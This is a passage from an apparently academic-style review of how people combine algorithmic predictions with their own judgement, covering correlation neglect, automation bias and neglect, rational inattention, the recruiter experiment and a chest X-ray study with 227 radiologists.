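| Algorithm's precision (τA) | Human alone | Algorithm alone | Assisted human who neglects overlap | Best possible combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

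The weak algorithm makes her decisions worse because it adds only 0.009 in value and she loses 0.020 by misusing it. When the algorithm is as precise as she is, she does better with it than either does alone, a result called complementarity. At a precision of 1.3, she still gains from seeing the prediction, but the county would do better with the algorithm alone. As the algorithm improves, her loss from misuse rises from 0.020 to 0.036, but the value it adds rises faster, from 0.009 to 0.073.

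Assistance helps only when τA exceeds (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1), which is 0.68 here. When τA exceeds about 1.10, the algorithm alone is the best choice, because its loss, 1/(τ0 + τA), is lower than that of the assisted human. Complementarity, where the assisted human does better than either the person or the algorithm alone, is possible only between these two thresholds. If λ is below one half, even a very weak algorithm helps, because most of its clues are new to the person. As λ rises, the range between the thresholds narrows, and with these precisions it disappears at λ = 0.75. Above that value, the county should rely on either the person alone or the algorithm alone, however good the algorithm is.

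A better algorithm does not necessarily overlap less with what the person already knows. If developers draw more clues from the same pool of records, the proportions of new and redundant clues stay roughly constant, and so does λ. It changes when the algorithm gets a new kind of data or the person starts looking at different things. The paper concludes that as algorithms improve, the algorithm alone must eventually beat a person who keeps neglecting overlap. This assumes that the person never learns to allow for the overlap. Developers could also postpone that point by training algorithms to predict what people miss.

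*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and lets the person discount the algorithm as well as double-count it. Discounting the algorithm partly protects her from a weak one. If she neglects overlap completely but gives the algorithm full weight, a weak algorithm can make her decisions worse whenever λ exceeds 0.5. If she gives it half weight, λ has to exceed 0.75. But discounting also means she gains less from a strong algorithm. With λ at 0.5, the algorithm alone starts to outperform a person who gives it full weight when its information is 1.62 times as good as hers. If she gives it half weight, this happens at 1.41 times.

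Correlation neglect does only modest harm in this model. According to the model's formula, a person who is right 76% of the time alone, and who gives full weight to an algorithm that only repeats what she already knows, is still right at least about 74.8% of the time. Correlation neglect can therefore explain a lack of improvement much more easily than a large decline in accuracy.

### Giving a prediction the wrong weight

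The economist David Grether proposed a simple way to describe people who put the wrong weight on evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to predictions from AI. In the caseworker's terms, it reads

log(her final odds of danger) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + d × log(odds of danger on her own information).

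The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the algorithm is to give this prediction when the danger is real than when it is not, given what she already knows. When b and d both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, and automation bias when b is larger.

If a caseworker's own information puts the odds of danger at 1 to 3, a warning from the 80% algorithm, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, should raise her probability to 57%, as before. If b is one half, she only doubles the odds and arrives at 40%. If b is 2, she multiplies them by 16 and arrives at 84%. The earlier caseworker who mistook a 60% algorithm for an 80% one had a b of about 3.4.

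Agarwal and colleagues show that assistance still helps when automation neglect is the only error. This is the underreaction discussed earlier, where b is between 0 and 1 and d is 1. The decision-maker's belief moves only part of the way to the correct posterior, so it crosses her cutoff only if the correct posterior does too, and every decision she changes is one she should change.

Neglecting dependence is more dangerous, because it can move her belief past the correct posterior. Suppose a caller says that a child has missed weeks of school, which doubles the odds of danger from 1:3 to 2:3, or a probability of 40%. An algorithm then flags the case solely because of those absences. The flag adds no information, so the probability should stay at 40%. If she treats the flag as independent evidence, she doubles the odds again, arrives at 57% and opens an unwarranted investigation. If she also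 gave the flag only half weight, she would stop at 49% and leave the case alone, so correcting only her distrust would make her decision worse. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists in their experiment made both errors.

ChatBench, an experiment with online workers, provides clear evidence of underweighting. The workers first answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning alone and stated their confidence. They then saw a response from one of two language models released in 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and gave a final answer. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of first and final answers. Assistance raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, but workers gave the model's information only a little over a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule required. Workers who used GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for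 the model alone. With Llama, workers and model together did about as well as the model alone.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule for cases where worker and model disagreed. It chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule sided with the model in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for workers, and accuracy rose to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers, who could read the model's reasoning and reject an answer that made no sense. Some of the estimated distrust of the model may therefore be sound judgement about particular answers. The data are also a weak test of correlation neglect, because the estimated overlap between the workers' evidence and the model's was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, which left little to count twice. The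 assumption that workers ignored the overlap completely fitted the data poorly, but the estimates could not show how far they allowed for it.

Grether's formula may not describe how people respond to a bare recommendation. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. According to the formula, a recommendation of fixed strength should move people most when they are unsure. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises a 50% estimate to 80%, but a 5% estimate only to 17%. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people instead moved furthest when the recommendation contradicted a confident opinion, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed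 what they already firmly believed.

Two other rules predicted the answers better. In one, a person moves part of the way towards the nearest belief that is consistent with the recommendation. If she starts at 10% and hears "over 21", the nearest consistent belief is 50%, and going halfway brings her to 30%. If she starts at 70%, her belief is already consistent with the recommendation and does not change. Individuals varied a good deal around the averages, since fewer than half of the participants individually passed the test for ignoring confirmation.

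Ignoring an algorithm's agreement does no harm when the cutoff for acting is 50%, because the agreement does not change the choice, but it can change the decision when the cutoff is high. For example, someone who is 75% sure and must be 90% sure before acting should become 92% sure when an independent algorithm that is right 80% of the time agrees with her. If she treats the agreement as no new information, she fails to act. However, the face experiment used verbal recommendations, and people who see a numerical probability may revise their beliefs differently.

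### Knowing when to depart from the algorithm

A person can give the algorithm the right weight on average and still make errors by using the same weight in every case. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting. The person averages her own forecast and the algorithm's using fixed weights, whether or not she has private information about the case.

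Suppose a shop manager always averages the algorithm's forecast with her own. For one product, the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units but has no data on a local festival that will add 50. Her own rough forecast is 170, so she settles on 135, when the correct figure is 150. For another product, she has no private information, and the algorithm's forecast of 100 is the best available. Her own guess is 80, so she settles on 90. She relies too much on the algorithm for the first product, where she has information to add, and too little for the second, where she has none. No other fixed weight would be right for both products.

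In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to forecast demand for 20 products. Participants tended towards naive weighting, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. A second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling people what information the algorithm uses, even if its inner workings stay hidden. Prediction error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's figure. In the festival example, the manager would start from 100 and add 50. This encouragement reduced error by 34%.

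Both remedies address double-counting as well as incorrect weighting. A person who can see which facts the algorithm used can tell which of her own facts are new. A person who adjusts the algorithm's prediction only for new facts avoids counting the others twice. This approach requires less knowledge than Bayes' rule, because she needs to know what the algorithm leaves out but not how accurate it is.

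That is an advantage, because people seem to be bad at judging accuracy. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or fail to appear in court before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each participant assessed 40 people on a scale from 0% to 100%. One group worked without an algorithm. The others saw its prediction in one of five ways:

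- as a plain number;
- as an answer already filled in, which they could change;
- after they had recorded a prediction of their own;
- with an explanation of the features that raised or lowered the risk;
- with the true outcome revealed after each answer.

Green and Chen scored each answer as 1 minus its squared error. In the court task, people without the algorithm averaged 0.750, the score for always answering 50%. People who saw only the algorithm's prediction averaged 0.774, those who made their own prediction before seeing it averaged 0.782, and the algorithm alone averaged 0.803. The ranking was the same in the loan task. Assistance therefore usually helped people do better than they would alone (augmentation), but it never helped them beat the algorithm, as complementarity would require.

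After the task, participants rated their own confidence and the algorithm's accuracy. Higher confidence was not associated with better predictions in any group, nor were higher ratings of the algorithm associated with better performance by the algorithm. In a few groups the relationship was negative. Only the group that saw explanations in the loan task relied on the algorithm more when its predictions were better. Three of the five court groups relied on it less when its predictions were better.

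The study's design partly explains these findings. Everyone in a task used the same algorithm, and its measured performance varied only because each person saw a different sample of 40 cases, so much of the variation was luck. Most participants also never learned the outcomes, so they could not check the algorithm's accuracy. But the group that did see outcomes was no better at judging accuracy, and in both tasks its predictions were worse than those of people who saw only the plain number. Because each outcome was a yes or a no, many people in this group moved their answers towards 0% and 100%. In the court task, 43% of the group matched the algorithm on the first case, but only 26% did so on average afterwards. Seeing one outcome at a time seems to mislead people about a prediction such as 30%, which describes how often something happens across many similar cases.

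### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Some psychologists have reported that people distrust algorithms, and others that people prefer them to human advisers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, usually their own, with money at stake. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to use it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

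In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph or how popular a song would be. Participants then received a number as advice and could revise their estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. Participants in the appreciation experiments compared an algorithm with another adviser, generally without having seen either make a mistake. Participants who showed aversion had seen the algorithm err, and many were choosing between it and their own judgement. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also used the algorithm's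 advice less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

We can't tell from either label whether someone gives a prediction the right weight. A person may prefer an algorithm's advice to a colleague's and still show automation neglect, which depends on how she weighs the algorithm's advice against her own judgment. The cause may be that she overrates her own information, as fact-checkers did in an experiment described later. She would then give too little weight to anyone's advice, not only an algorithm's.

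### Inaccurate beliefs about groups

The weight people give to a prediction can also depend on who it is about. In the court task, Green and Chen found that when the algorithm rated a defendant's risk higher than unaided participants had, people who saw the plain number moved about halfway towards it if the defendant was Black, but only 12% of the way if the defendant was white. The algorithm did not use race. Asking people to record their own prediction first reduced the difference from 38 percentage points to 7.

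Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that disparities can arise even when a decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule, if she starts with an inaccurate belief about how two groups differ. A common precaution against discrimination is to leave the protected trait, such as gender or race, out of the algorithm. This works in a narrow sense when the algorithm makes the decision, because two people who differ only in that trait get the same result. When a person makes the decision, however, leaving the trait out can increase disparities between the groups.

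Suppose that an employer estimates the test scores of applicants from two equally large groups who are otherwise alike. The true average gap between the groups is 2 points, but she believes that it is 10. An algorithm without the trait reports one average for everybody. She learns from it whether applicants in general are better or worse than she thought, but nothing about the gap, so her estimates for the two groups remain 10 points apart. An algorithm with the trait reports a separate average for each group, and these averages correct her. In the model, her new gap is a weighted average of her old belief and the truth,

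(σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²),

where δ is the gap she believed in, Δ the true gap, σ² the variance of individual scores, τ² the variance of her prior belief about each group's average, and n the number of past applicants in the data, half from each group. With σ = 10, τ = 5 and n = 72, the gap in her estimates falls from 10 points to 2.8 on average.

| Who decides | Gap if the algorithm omits the trait | Average gap if it includes the trait |
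|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0 | 2 |
| Person with the algorithm | 10 | 2.8 |

Gillis and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this reversal holds generally when the decision-maker overestimates a gap, unless her prior rules out the truth. Including the trait then also makes her decisions more accurate, so the usual trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment disappears. The argument requires her overestimate to be an honest mistake. If she treats one group worse because she wants to, better information will not change her goal. Gillis and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be other reasons to leave protected traits out of an algorithm.

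In one experiment, 1,241 participants guessed how well people had done on a mathematics test. For each test-taker, participants saw age, gender, education and the average score of similar people. Some participants saw averages that combined men and women, and others saw separate averages for each. When the profiles were weighted to match the actual population of test-takers, participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better, although women had. Among those who saw separate averages, the difference between guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

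The result, which Gillis and colleagues describe as preliminary, supports the prediction but does not fully support the proposed mechanism. Participants given combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. Separate averages raised the ratings of women, which made the guesses more accurate but also widened the gap between these similar men and women. Participants had apparently misjudged how education and age relate to mathematical performance for each gender, rather than simply thinking less of women. Whether including gender reduced disparity in this experiment therefore depends on whether one compares all women with all men or only those of similar age and education.

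## How a prediction changes the effort put into finding out

Most of the models so far assume that the decision-maker gets her private information without effort. A real caseworker has to phone the school, read old files or visit the family, and seeing a risk score first can change how much of this work she does. She may then know less when she decides than she would have without the score, even if she shares the county's goals and updates by Bayes' rule. Blackwell's result does not rule this out.

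### Enquiring until it stops being worthwhile

Economists describe this choice with rational inattention, a framework that goes back to Christopher Sims. A person keeps gathering information as long as the expected improvement in her decision justifies the effort. She then stops, knowing that she will sometimes be wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of someone who has many possible labels to choose from and checks only a few.

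The usual measure of the cost is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, entropy is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0.69 at 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%. Going from 50% sure to 90% sure therefore costs about 0.37 units, and going from 90% to 99% costs another 0.27. The first step buys 40 percentage points of certainty and the second only 9, so each point costs more than three times as much in the second step.

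Suppose that half of all reports involve danger, a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the effort the caseworker needs to reduce entropy by one unit counts as a loss of 0.455. Her best policy is to make enquiries until she is 90% sure either way. She is then right in 90% of cases, so decision quality is 0.90. Her effort comes to 0.17 per case, which leaves her a net benefit of 0.73. The county sees her decisions more easily than her effort, and it may care only about decision quality.

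With the algorithm that is right 80% of the time, she starts each case 80% sure and again enquires until she is 90% sure. After a warning, her enquiries confirm the danger seven times in eight and overturn the warning once. She is still right in 90% of cases, but the effort she puts into enquiries has halved, to 0.08. The algorithm's whole benefit is the work it saves her. The same would be true of any algorithm that was right up to 90% of the time; she would follow a better one without enquiring. A trial that counted only correct decisions would therefore show no effect from the 80% algorithm.

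### Why two states are safe

Chen, Lin and Huang prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that a prediction cannot lower decision quality when there are only two possible states and the effort of learning equals the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. This holds for any actions and payoffs.

Their general condition concerns the shape of a graph that plots the quality of the final decision, after whatever enquiries the person chooses to make, against her starting belief. An algorithm replaces that belief with one of several that average out to it. If the algorithm has two outputs, expected quality lies on the straight line between two points on the graph. If the graph is convex, meaning that such a line never passes below it, no algorithm can lower expected quality. If it is not convex, some two-output algorithm lowers expected quality for some starting belief.

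For the caseworker above, the graph is flat at 0.90 for starting probabilities between 10% and 90% and rises to 1 at either end, so it is convex. The general proof for two states starts with the best payoff she could get without enquiring, which is always a convex curve. Wherever she does enquire, she ends at one of two fixed probabilities, so her expected quality follows a straight line between the curve's values at those two probabilities. Replacing stretches of a convex curve with straight lines between their ends leaves it convex.

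Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, had already shown that in a narrower model, with two states, two actions and entropy costs, a machine's input always improves overall accuracy. They also found that the input can make some kinds of error, such as false positives, more common, and can lead people to work harder when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure.

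Both happen to the same caseworker if only 5% of reports involve danger. Without an algorithm, she is 95% sure that any report is harmless, so she closes them all unread. A warning from the 80%-accurate algorithm raises the probability of danger to 17%, which is enough to make enquiries worthwhile. Out of 1,000 reports, she now looks into the 230 with a warning. Missed cases fall from 50 to about 31, and needless investigations rise from none to about 2.

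### How quality can fall with three states

Chen, Lin and Huang's medical example, mentioned earlier for its 17.6% loss of decision quality, has three kinds of patient. Treatment is mildly useful for low-risk patients (a payoff of 1), harmful for patients with a contraindication (−3) and very useful for severe cases (3). Not treating a patient has a payoff of 0. The doctor's prior probabilities are 0.3 for low risk, 0.6 for contraindicated and 0.1 for severe, and reducing entropy by one unit lowers her payoff by 1.

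Treating everyone without testing would lose 1.2 per patient. Testing until she was certain would cost 0.90 and bring in only 0.60. She therefore does some testing, at a cost of 0.244, but stops before she is certain. With the algorithm, which makes no errors, she knows before any tests whether the patient is a severe case.

| Per 1,000 patients | Payoff from treating each | Treated without the algorithm | Treated with it |
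|---|---|---|---|
| 300 low-risk | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| 600 contraindicated | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 severe | 3 | 86 | 100 |

With the algorithm, she treats the severe cases and tests no one. Decision quality falls from 0.364 to 0.300 per patient, but her net benefit rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

The algorithm finds the severe cases better than she did and ends her mistaken treatments. The entire loss falls on the low-risk patients. When the severe cases were still unidentified, testing was worth the effort, and it also identified many low-risk patients. Once the algorithm has picked out the severe cases, only low-risk patients are left to find, and finding each one is worth 1. Sorting the remaining patients perfectly would gain 0.33 per patient but take effort valued at 0.64, and no less thorough test is worth the effort either, so she stops testing. This can happen because there are three states,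 so a prediction that answers one question can remove her reason to investigate another. With two states there is only one question, and a prediction can only bring her closer to the answer.

A second mechanism redirects effort without stopping it. Suppose a triage nurse sorts cases into three serious categories, where a correct label is worth 30, and a routine category, where it is worth 5. Routine cases make up 62% of the total, but checking takes so much effort that she does little of it, and only to tell the serious categories apart. She never labels anything routine. An algorithm then raises the probability of "routine" to 70% for four-fifths of cases and lowers it to 30% for the rest. In the first group, she now labels about 85% of cases routine and checks much less. Chen, Lin and Huang call this attention dilution. Her total checking effort falls by almost half, but quality falls by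 only 0.6%, from 4.594 to 4.567. When checking effort is modelled as an entropy cost, an algorithm can lower quality in labelling problems like this only if there are at least four categories and the stakes are unequal.

### Better predictions can make things worse before they make them better

Chen, Lin and Huang show that whenever an algorithm lowers quality, there is a series of increasingly informative algorithms along which quality first falls and then rises. In the treatment example, if the hospital releases the algorithm's output for a random share of patients, quality falls from 0.364 to 0.300 as that share grows from none to all. If the hospital then replaces the output with a complete diagnosis for a growing share of patients, quality rises towards 0.600, passing its original level when about 21% of patients have a complete diagnosis. Every step is an improvement in Blackwell's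 sense. Xu's reluctant caseworker also did worse with a moderately good algorithm, but he disagreed with the county about when to act, whereas the doctor differs from her hospital only in that she pays for the tests.

Making a prediction easier to use does not necessarily help. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) applies rational inattention to how a decision-maker reads the prediction. A precise probability is more valuable to her but takes more attention to process, so a coarser output that already accounts for how serious each kind of error is can serve her better. But in one of Chen, Lin and Huang's examples, quality is 3.71 when the prediction is too laborious to read and 3.47 when reading it takes no effort, because she has less reason to check for herself when the prediction is easy to absorb.

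In all these cases the decision-maker's net benefit still rises, as it always does when effort is measured using entropy. It can fall when the measure of uncertainty is based on squared probabilities instead. Chen, Lin and Huang give an example with the same treatment payoffs but a different prior and algorithm, in which decision quality falls by 22.5% and net benefit by 21.1%. The decision-maker cannot avoid this loss by ignoring the prediction, because she cannot unlearn it. Before seeing it, she could completely separate contraindicated patients from severe ones with 0.484 units of effort. After the algorithm rules out low risk, even an incomplete separation takes 0.523 units. Whether any real form of checking becomes harder in this way is an open question.

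### When a check costs the same however sure one is

The guarantee for two states depends on the model's measure of the effort needed to gather information. If that measure is the fall in entropy, becoming certain takes 0.20 units of effort for a caseworker who is already 95% sure and 0.69 for one who is 50% sure, even though a home visit takes an afternoon in both cases.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models a recruiter who can either make a fixed effort C to learn for certain whether a candidate is good or rely on an algorithm's score. She does so only if her posterior probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C.

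In a simple example, a caseworker's home visits always reveal the truth, half of all reports involve real danger, and she considers the burden of a visit one-tenth as bad as a wrong decision. If the algorithm is right less than 90% of the time, she visits every family and is never wrong. Once its accuracy passes 90%, she stops visiting and relies on the prediction, so the accuracy of her decisions drops from 100% to 90%. Her accuracy then rises with the algorithm's, reaching 95% when the algorithm is right 95% of the time and 100% only when it is perfect. Dell'Acqua's algorithm gives a continuous score, which makes the decline gradual, but decisions are still perfect when the algorithm is useless or infallible, and worse in between.

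Dell'Acqua's model also implies that people who underrate the algorithm decide better, because distrust makes them check. This depends on the assumption that checks never fail. As he acknowledges, that assumption excludes cases where the algorithm is more accurate than the person who overrules it.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each applicant had done in mathematics. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no algorithm or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and the instructions told them its accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with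 feedback. The results below cover the other 32 applications and only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Each figure for an assisted group is the average for recruiters without an algorithm plus the estimated effect of the group's algorithm.

| Accuracy of the algorithm | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
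| No algorithm | n/a | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The experiment is well known for showing that recruiters did better with the worse algorithm, but the evidence for this is weak. For interview decisions, the difference is one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also reflects the recruiters' confidence, the group with the 75% algorithm was ahead by about 0.2 points, which is borderline (p = 0.06). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless describes the results as "clear and striking". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a stronger version from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none, although the estimates point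 slightly the other way.

The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent ten seconds longer on each application than those with no algorithm, a 50% increase. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm spent about as long as those with none. Recruiters clicked to uncover sections of an application, and the number of clicks hardly differed between groups, so those with the 75% algorithm did not clearly look at more.

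A recruiter who copied the 85% algorithm every time would have been right 85% of the time, more than ten percentage points above the group's actual accuracy. Recruiters with the nearly perfect algorithm overrode it in about 15% of cases and clicked as much as the other recruiters did. Giving a prediction too little weight, the error discussed in the previous section, explains these losses better than lack of effort does. The pay may have helped sustain their effort. Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters for an hour at their usual rate, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, so they gained little by hurrying.

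The benefit seems to have depended on the recruiters' experience. The 75% algorithm raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points among recruiters with considerable hiring experience and by 0.4 points among the others. With the nearly perfect algorithm, the less experienced recruiters gained 16.8 points and the more experienced 10.9. Dell'Acqua concludes that experts think for themselves more, which helps when the algorithm is weak and hurts when it is strong, but the subgroups are small.

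### Time, search and where the saved effort goes

Time is a rough measure of effort. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged images and could revise some answers after seeing a recommendation. Their first answers took 14 seconds on average, and accuracy was 2.2 points lower for each additional 10 seconds. In a task like that, an algorithm could save considerable time without reducing accuracy. Among fact-checkers, in an experiment described later, predictions reduced effort only slightly. The theory requires both that people search less and that the information they no longer find would have been useful. The recruiter experiment does not establish either condition for a good algorithm compared with no algorithm.

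An institution may also benefit from the saved effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited capacity who chooses how much effort to put into each project. Putting less into each lets her take on more projects. In the model, a better AI system always raises total output if she judges its ability correctly. A county with a backlog of reports might accept slightly worse decisions on each one if its caseworkers could get through many more.

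The danger in this model comes from misjudging the system. A worker who overrates it cuts her effort too far, and over some range, improving the system then lowers total output. A worker who underrates it puts too much effort into each project, so output still rises as the system improves, but more slowly. Qi and Wang also describe two related models from 2025. In one, by Lu and Tomlin, managers put less effort into their own demand forecasts once they have a machine's forecast. In the other, by Bastani and Cachon, a more reliable AI system makes it harder to pay people to stay vigilant. Correcting people's beliefs about the system would not solve this incentive problem.

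There is some evidence that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared 600 people's predictions with completion times from a separate sample, and found that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 field experiment by the evaluator METR, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them over 20% faster. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards still believed that the tools had saved them time. Those tools are now well out of date. Both studies also measured speed, so neither shows that people who overrate an algorithm's accuracy check its predictions less.

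## An experiment with 227 radiologists

When a doctor departs from an algorithm's prediction, records of past decisions rarely show whether she misjudged the probability of disease or used a different cutoff for acting on it. Agarwal and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the two explanations. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, state the probability that each condition was present, and then say whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They also timed the readings to see whether radiologists who had a prediction spent less time on the image.

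### Four versions of the same task

The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. The radiologists worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an algorithm's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes were a single word, such as "Trauma", but a history can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pus from pneumonia, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely.

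The algorithm, CheXpert, is a neural network from 2019 that was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each condition using only the image, so the patient's history is private information in the sense of the earlier sections (the study calls it contextual information). The main results concern two broad categories that the researchers registered in advance: airspace opacity, where something denser than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest.

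Ideally, the same radiologist would assess the same patient with and without a prediction, but she might remember the first reading during the second. The researchers therefore used three designs with different weaknesses.

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition | Nobody reads the same patient twice |
| 2 | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists may remember earlier sessions |
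| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without predictions and then with them | A second look may help by itself |

Memory of earlier predictions does not seem to have influenced the radiologists much. In the second design, their assessments moved towards a prediction when they saw it in the current session, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier one.

Participants in the first and third designs worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals. The companies received between $7.50 and $13 per patient and paid their radiologists by the case. Some participants, chosen at random, could also win $120, and a lower squared error raised their chance of winning. This bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants in the second design were staff of a Vietnamese hospital group and received no payment from the study.

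Agarwal and colleagues could not use a definitive test to determine which patients had each condition. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, surgery or autopsy, and where a definitive test exists, they order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the condition. The researchers instead used the opinions of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital as their standard. Each specialist had at least ten years' experience and saw the X-ray and history of all 324 patients. A condition counted as present if the average probability the five gave it was above 50%. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with the five specialists. In about 30% of the main cases, their average did not differ reliably from 50%.

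### Average effects

The study measures performance as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a condition receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The algorithm scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own readings scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained useful information that was missing from the algorithm's predictions.

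The predictions nevertheless did not make the radiologists more accurate. When they saw only the X-ray, their stated probabilities were on average 22.6 percentage points away from the standard, which is 100% for a condition that is present and 0% for one that is absent. Adding the predictions increased this distance by 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Adding the patient's history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4%.

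The gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the algorithm's predictions shrank by 18%, so they were taking the predictions into account. They did not seem to put in less effort, since readings took about 4% longer with predictions than without. A different cutoff cannot explain the result, because it affects a radiologist's recommendation, not the probability she states. The remaining explanation is how the radiologists combined the prediction with what they knew.

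These averages depend partly on who sets the standard. Each change in the table is the effect of adding one item to the X-ray, measured in percentage points of distance from the standard, so a negative number is an improvement. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.4 points.

| Standard | Radiologists the algorithm outperforms | Adding predictions | Adding history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts, condition present above 50% | 78% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
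| Five experts, condition present above 30% | 78% | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Five experts, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Other participants, who saw the history | 43% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants, who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +1.9 | +0.3 |

The predictions help most, by 0.6 points, when the standard is the experts' average probability instead of a yes or no, but the benefit is not large under any standard. The evidence that the history helps is weaker than the headline result suggests. The five experts had seen the history, so a radiologist who also sees it will tend to agree with them more, and the benefit disappears when the standard comes from participants who saw only the X-ray. The algorithm's lead over most radiologists also depends on using the experts as the standard. The algorithm outperforms fewer than half of the radiologists when judged against the pooled opinion of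 the other participants, though that standard favours radiologists who read unaided because it comes from unaided readings.

### Where predictions helped and where they did harm

The average effect was near zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the algorithm put the probability of a condition below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction made assessments closer to the standard. When the prediction was in the middle of the range, those who saw it made assessments further from the standard and more wrong decisions.

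Someone who updates correctly should not lose in this way. Distance from the standard is a slightly unfair test, because the correct probability does not always minimise it. If 40% of certain patients have a condition, a radiologist who says 10% for all of them is on average 42 points from the standard, while one who correctly says 40% is 48 points away. But Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correct updating would have reduced the distance for middling predictions too, so the choice of measure does not explain the harm.

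They also sorted cases by what the radiologist had said without the algorithm. Predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Part of this apparent harm could arise even if the predictions had no effect. People's readings vary from one occasion to the next, so a radiologist who says 5% the first time will tend to say something higher the second time, which is usually less accurate because the condition is absent in most such cases. Sorting by the algorithm's prediction avoids this problem, so the results sorted that way are stronger evidence.

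### What a correct update would have been

In a typical laboratory study of updating, the experimenter invents the evidence and can calculate the right answer. In this experiment, nobody knew in advance how the algorithm's evidence related to what each radiologist saw in the same image. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that relationship from the second and third designs, in which the same radiologist read the same patient's case with and without the prediction.

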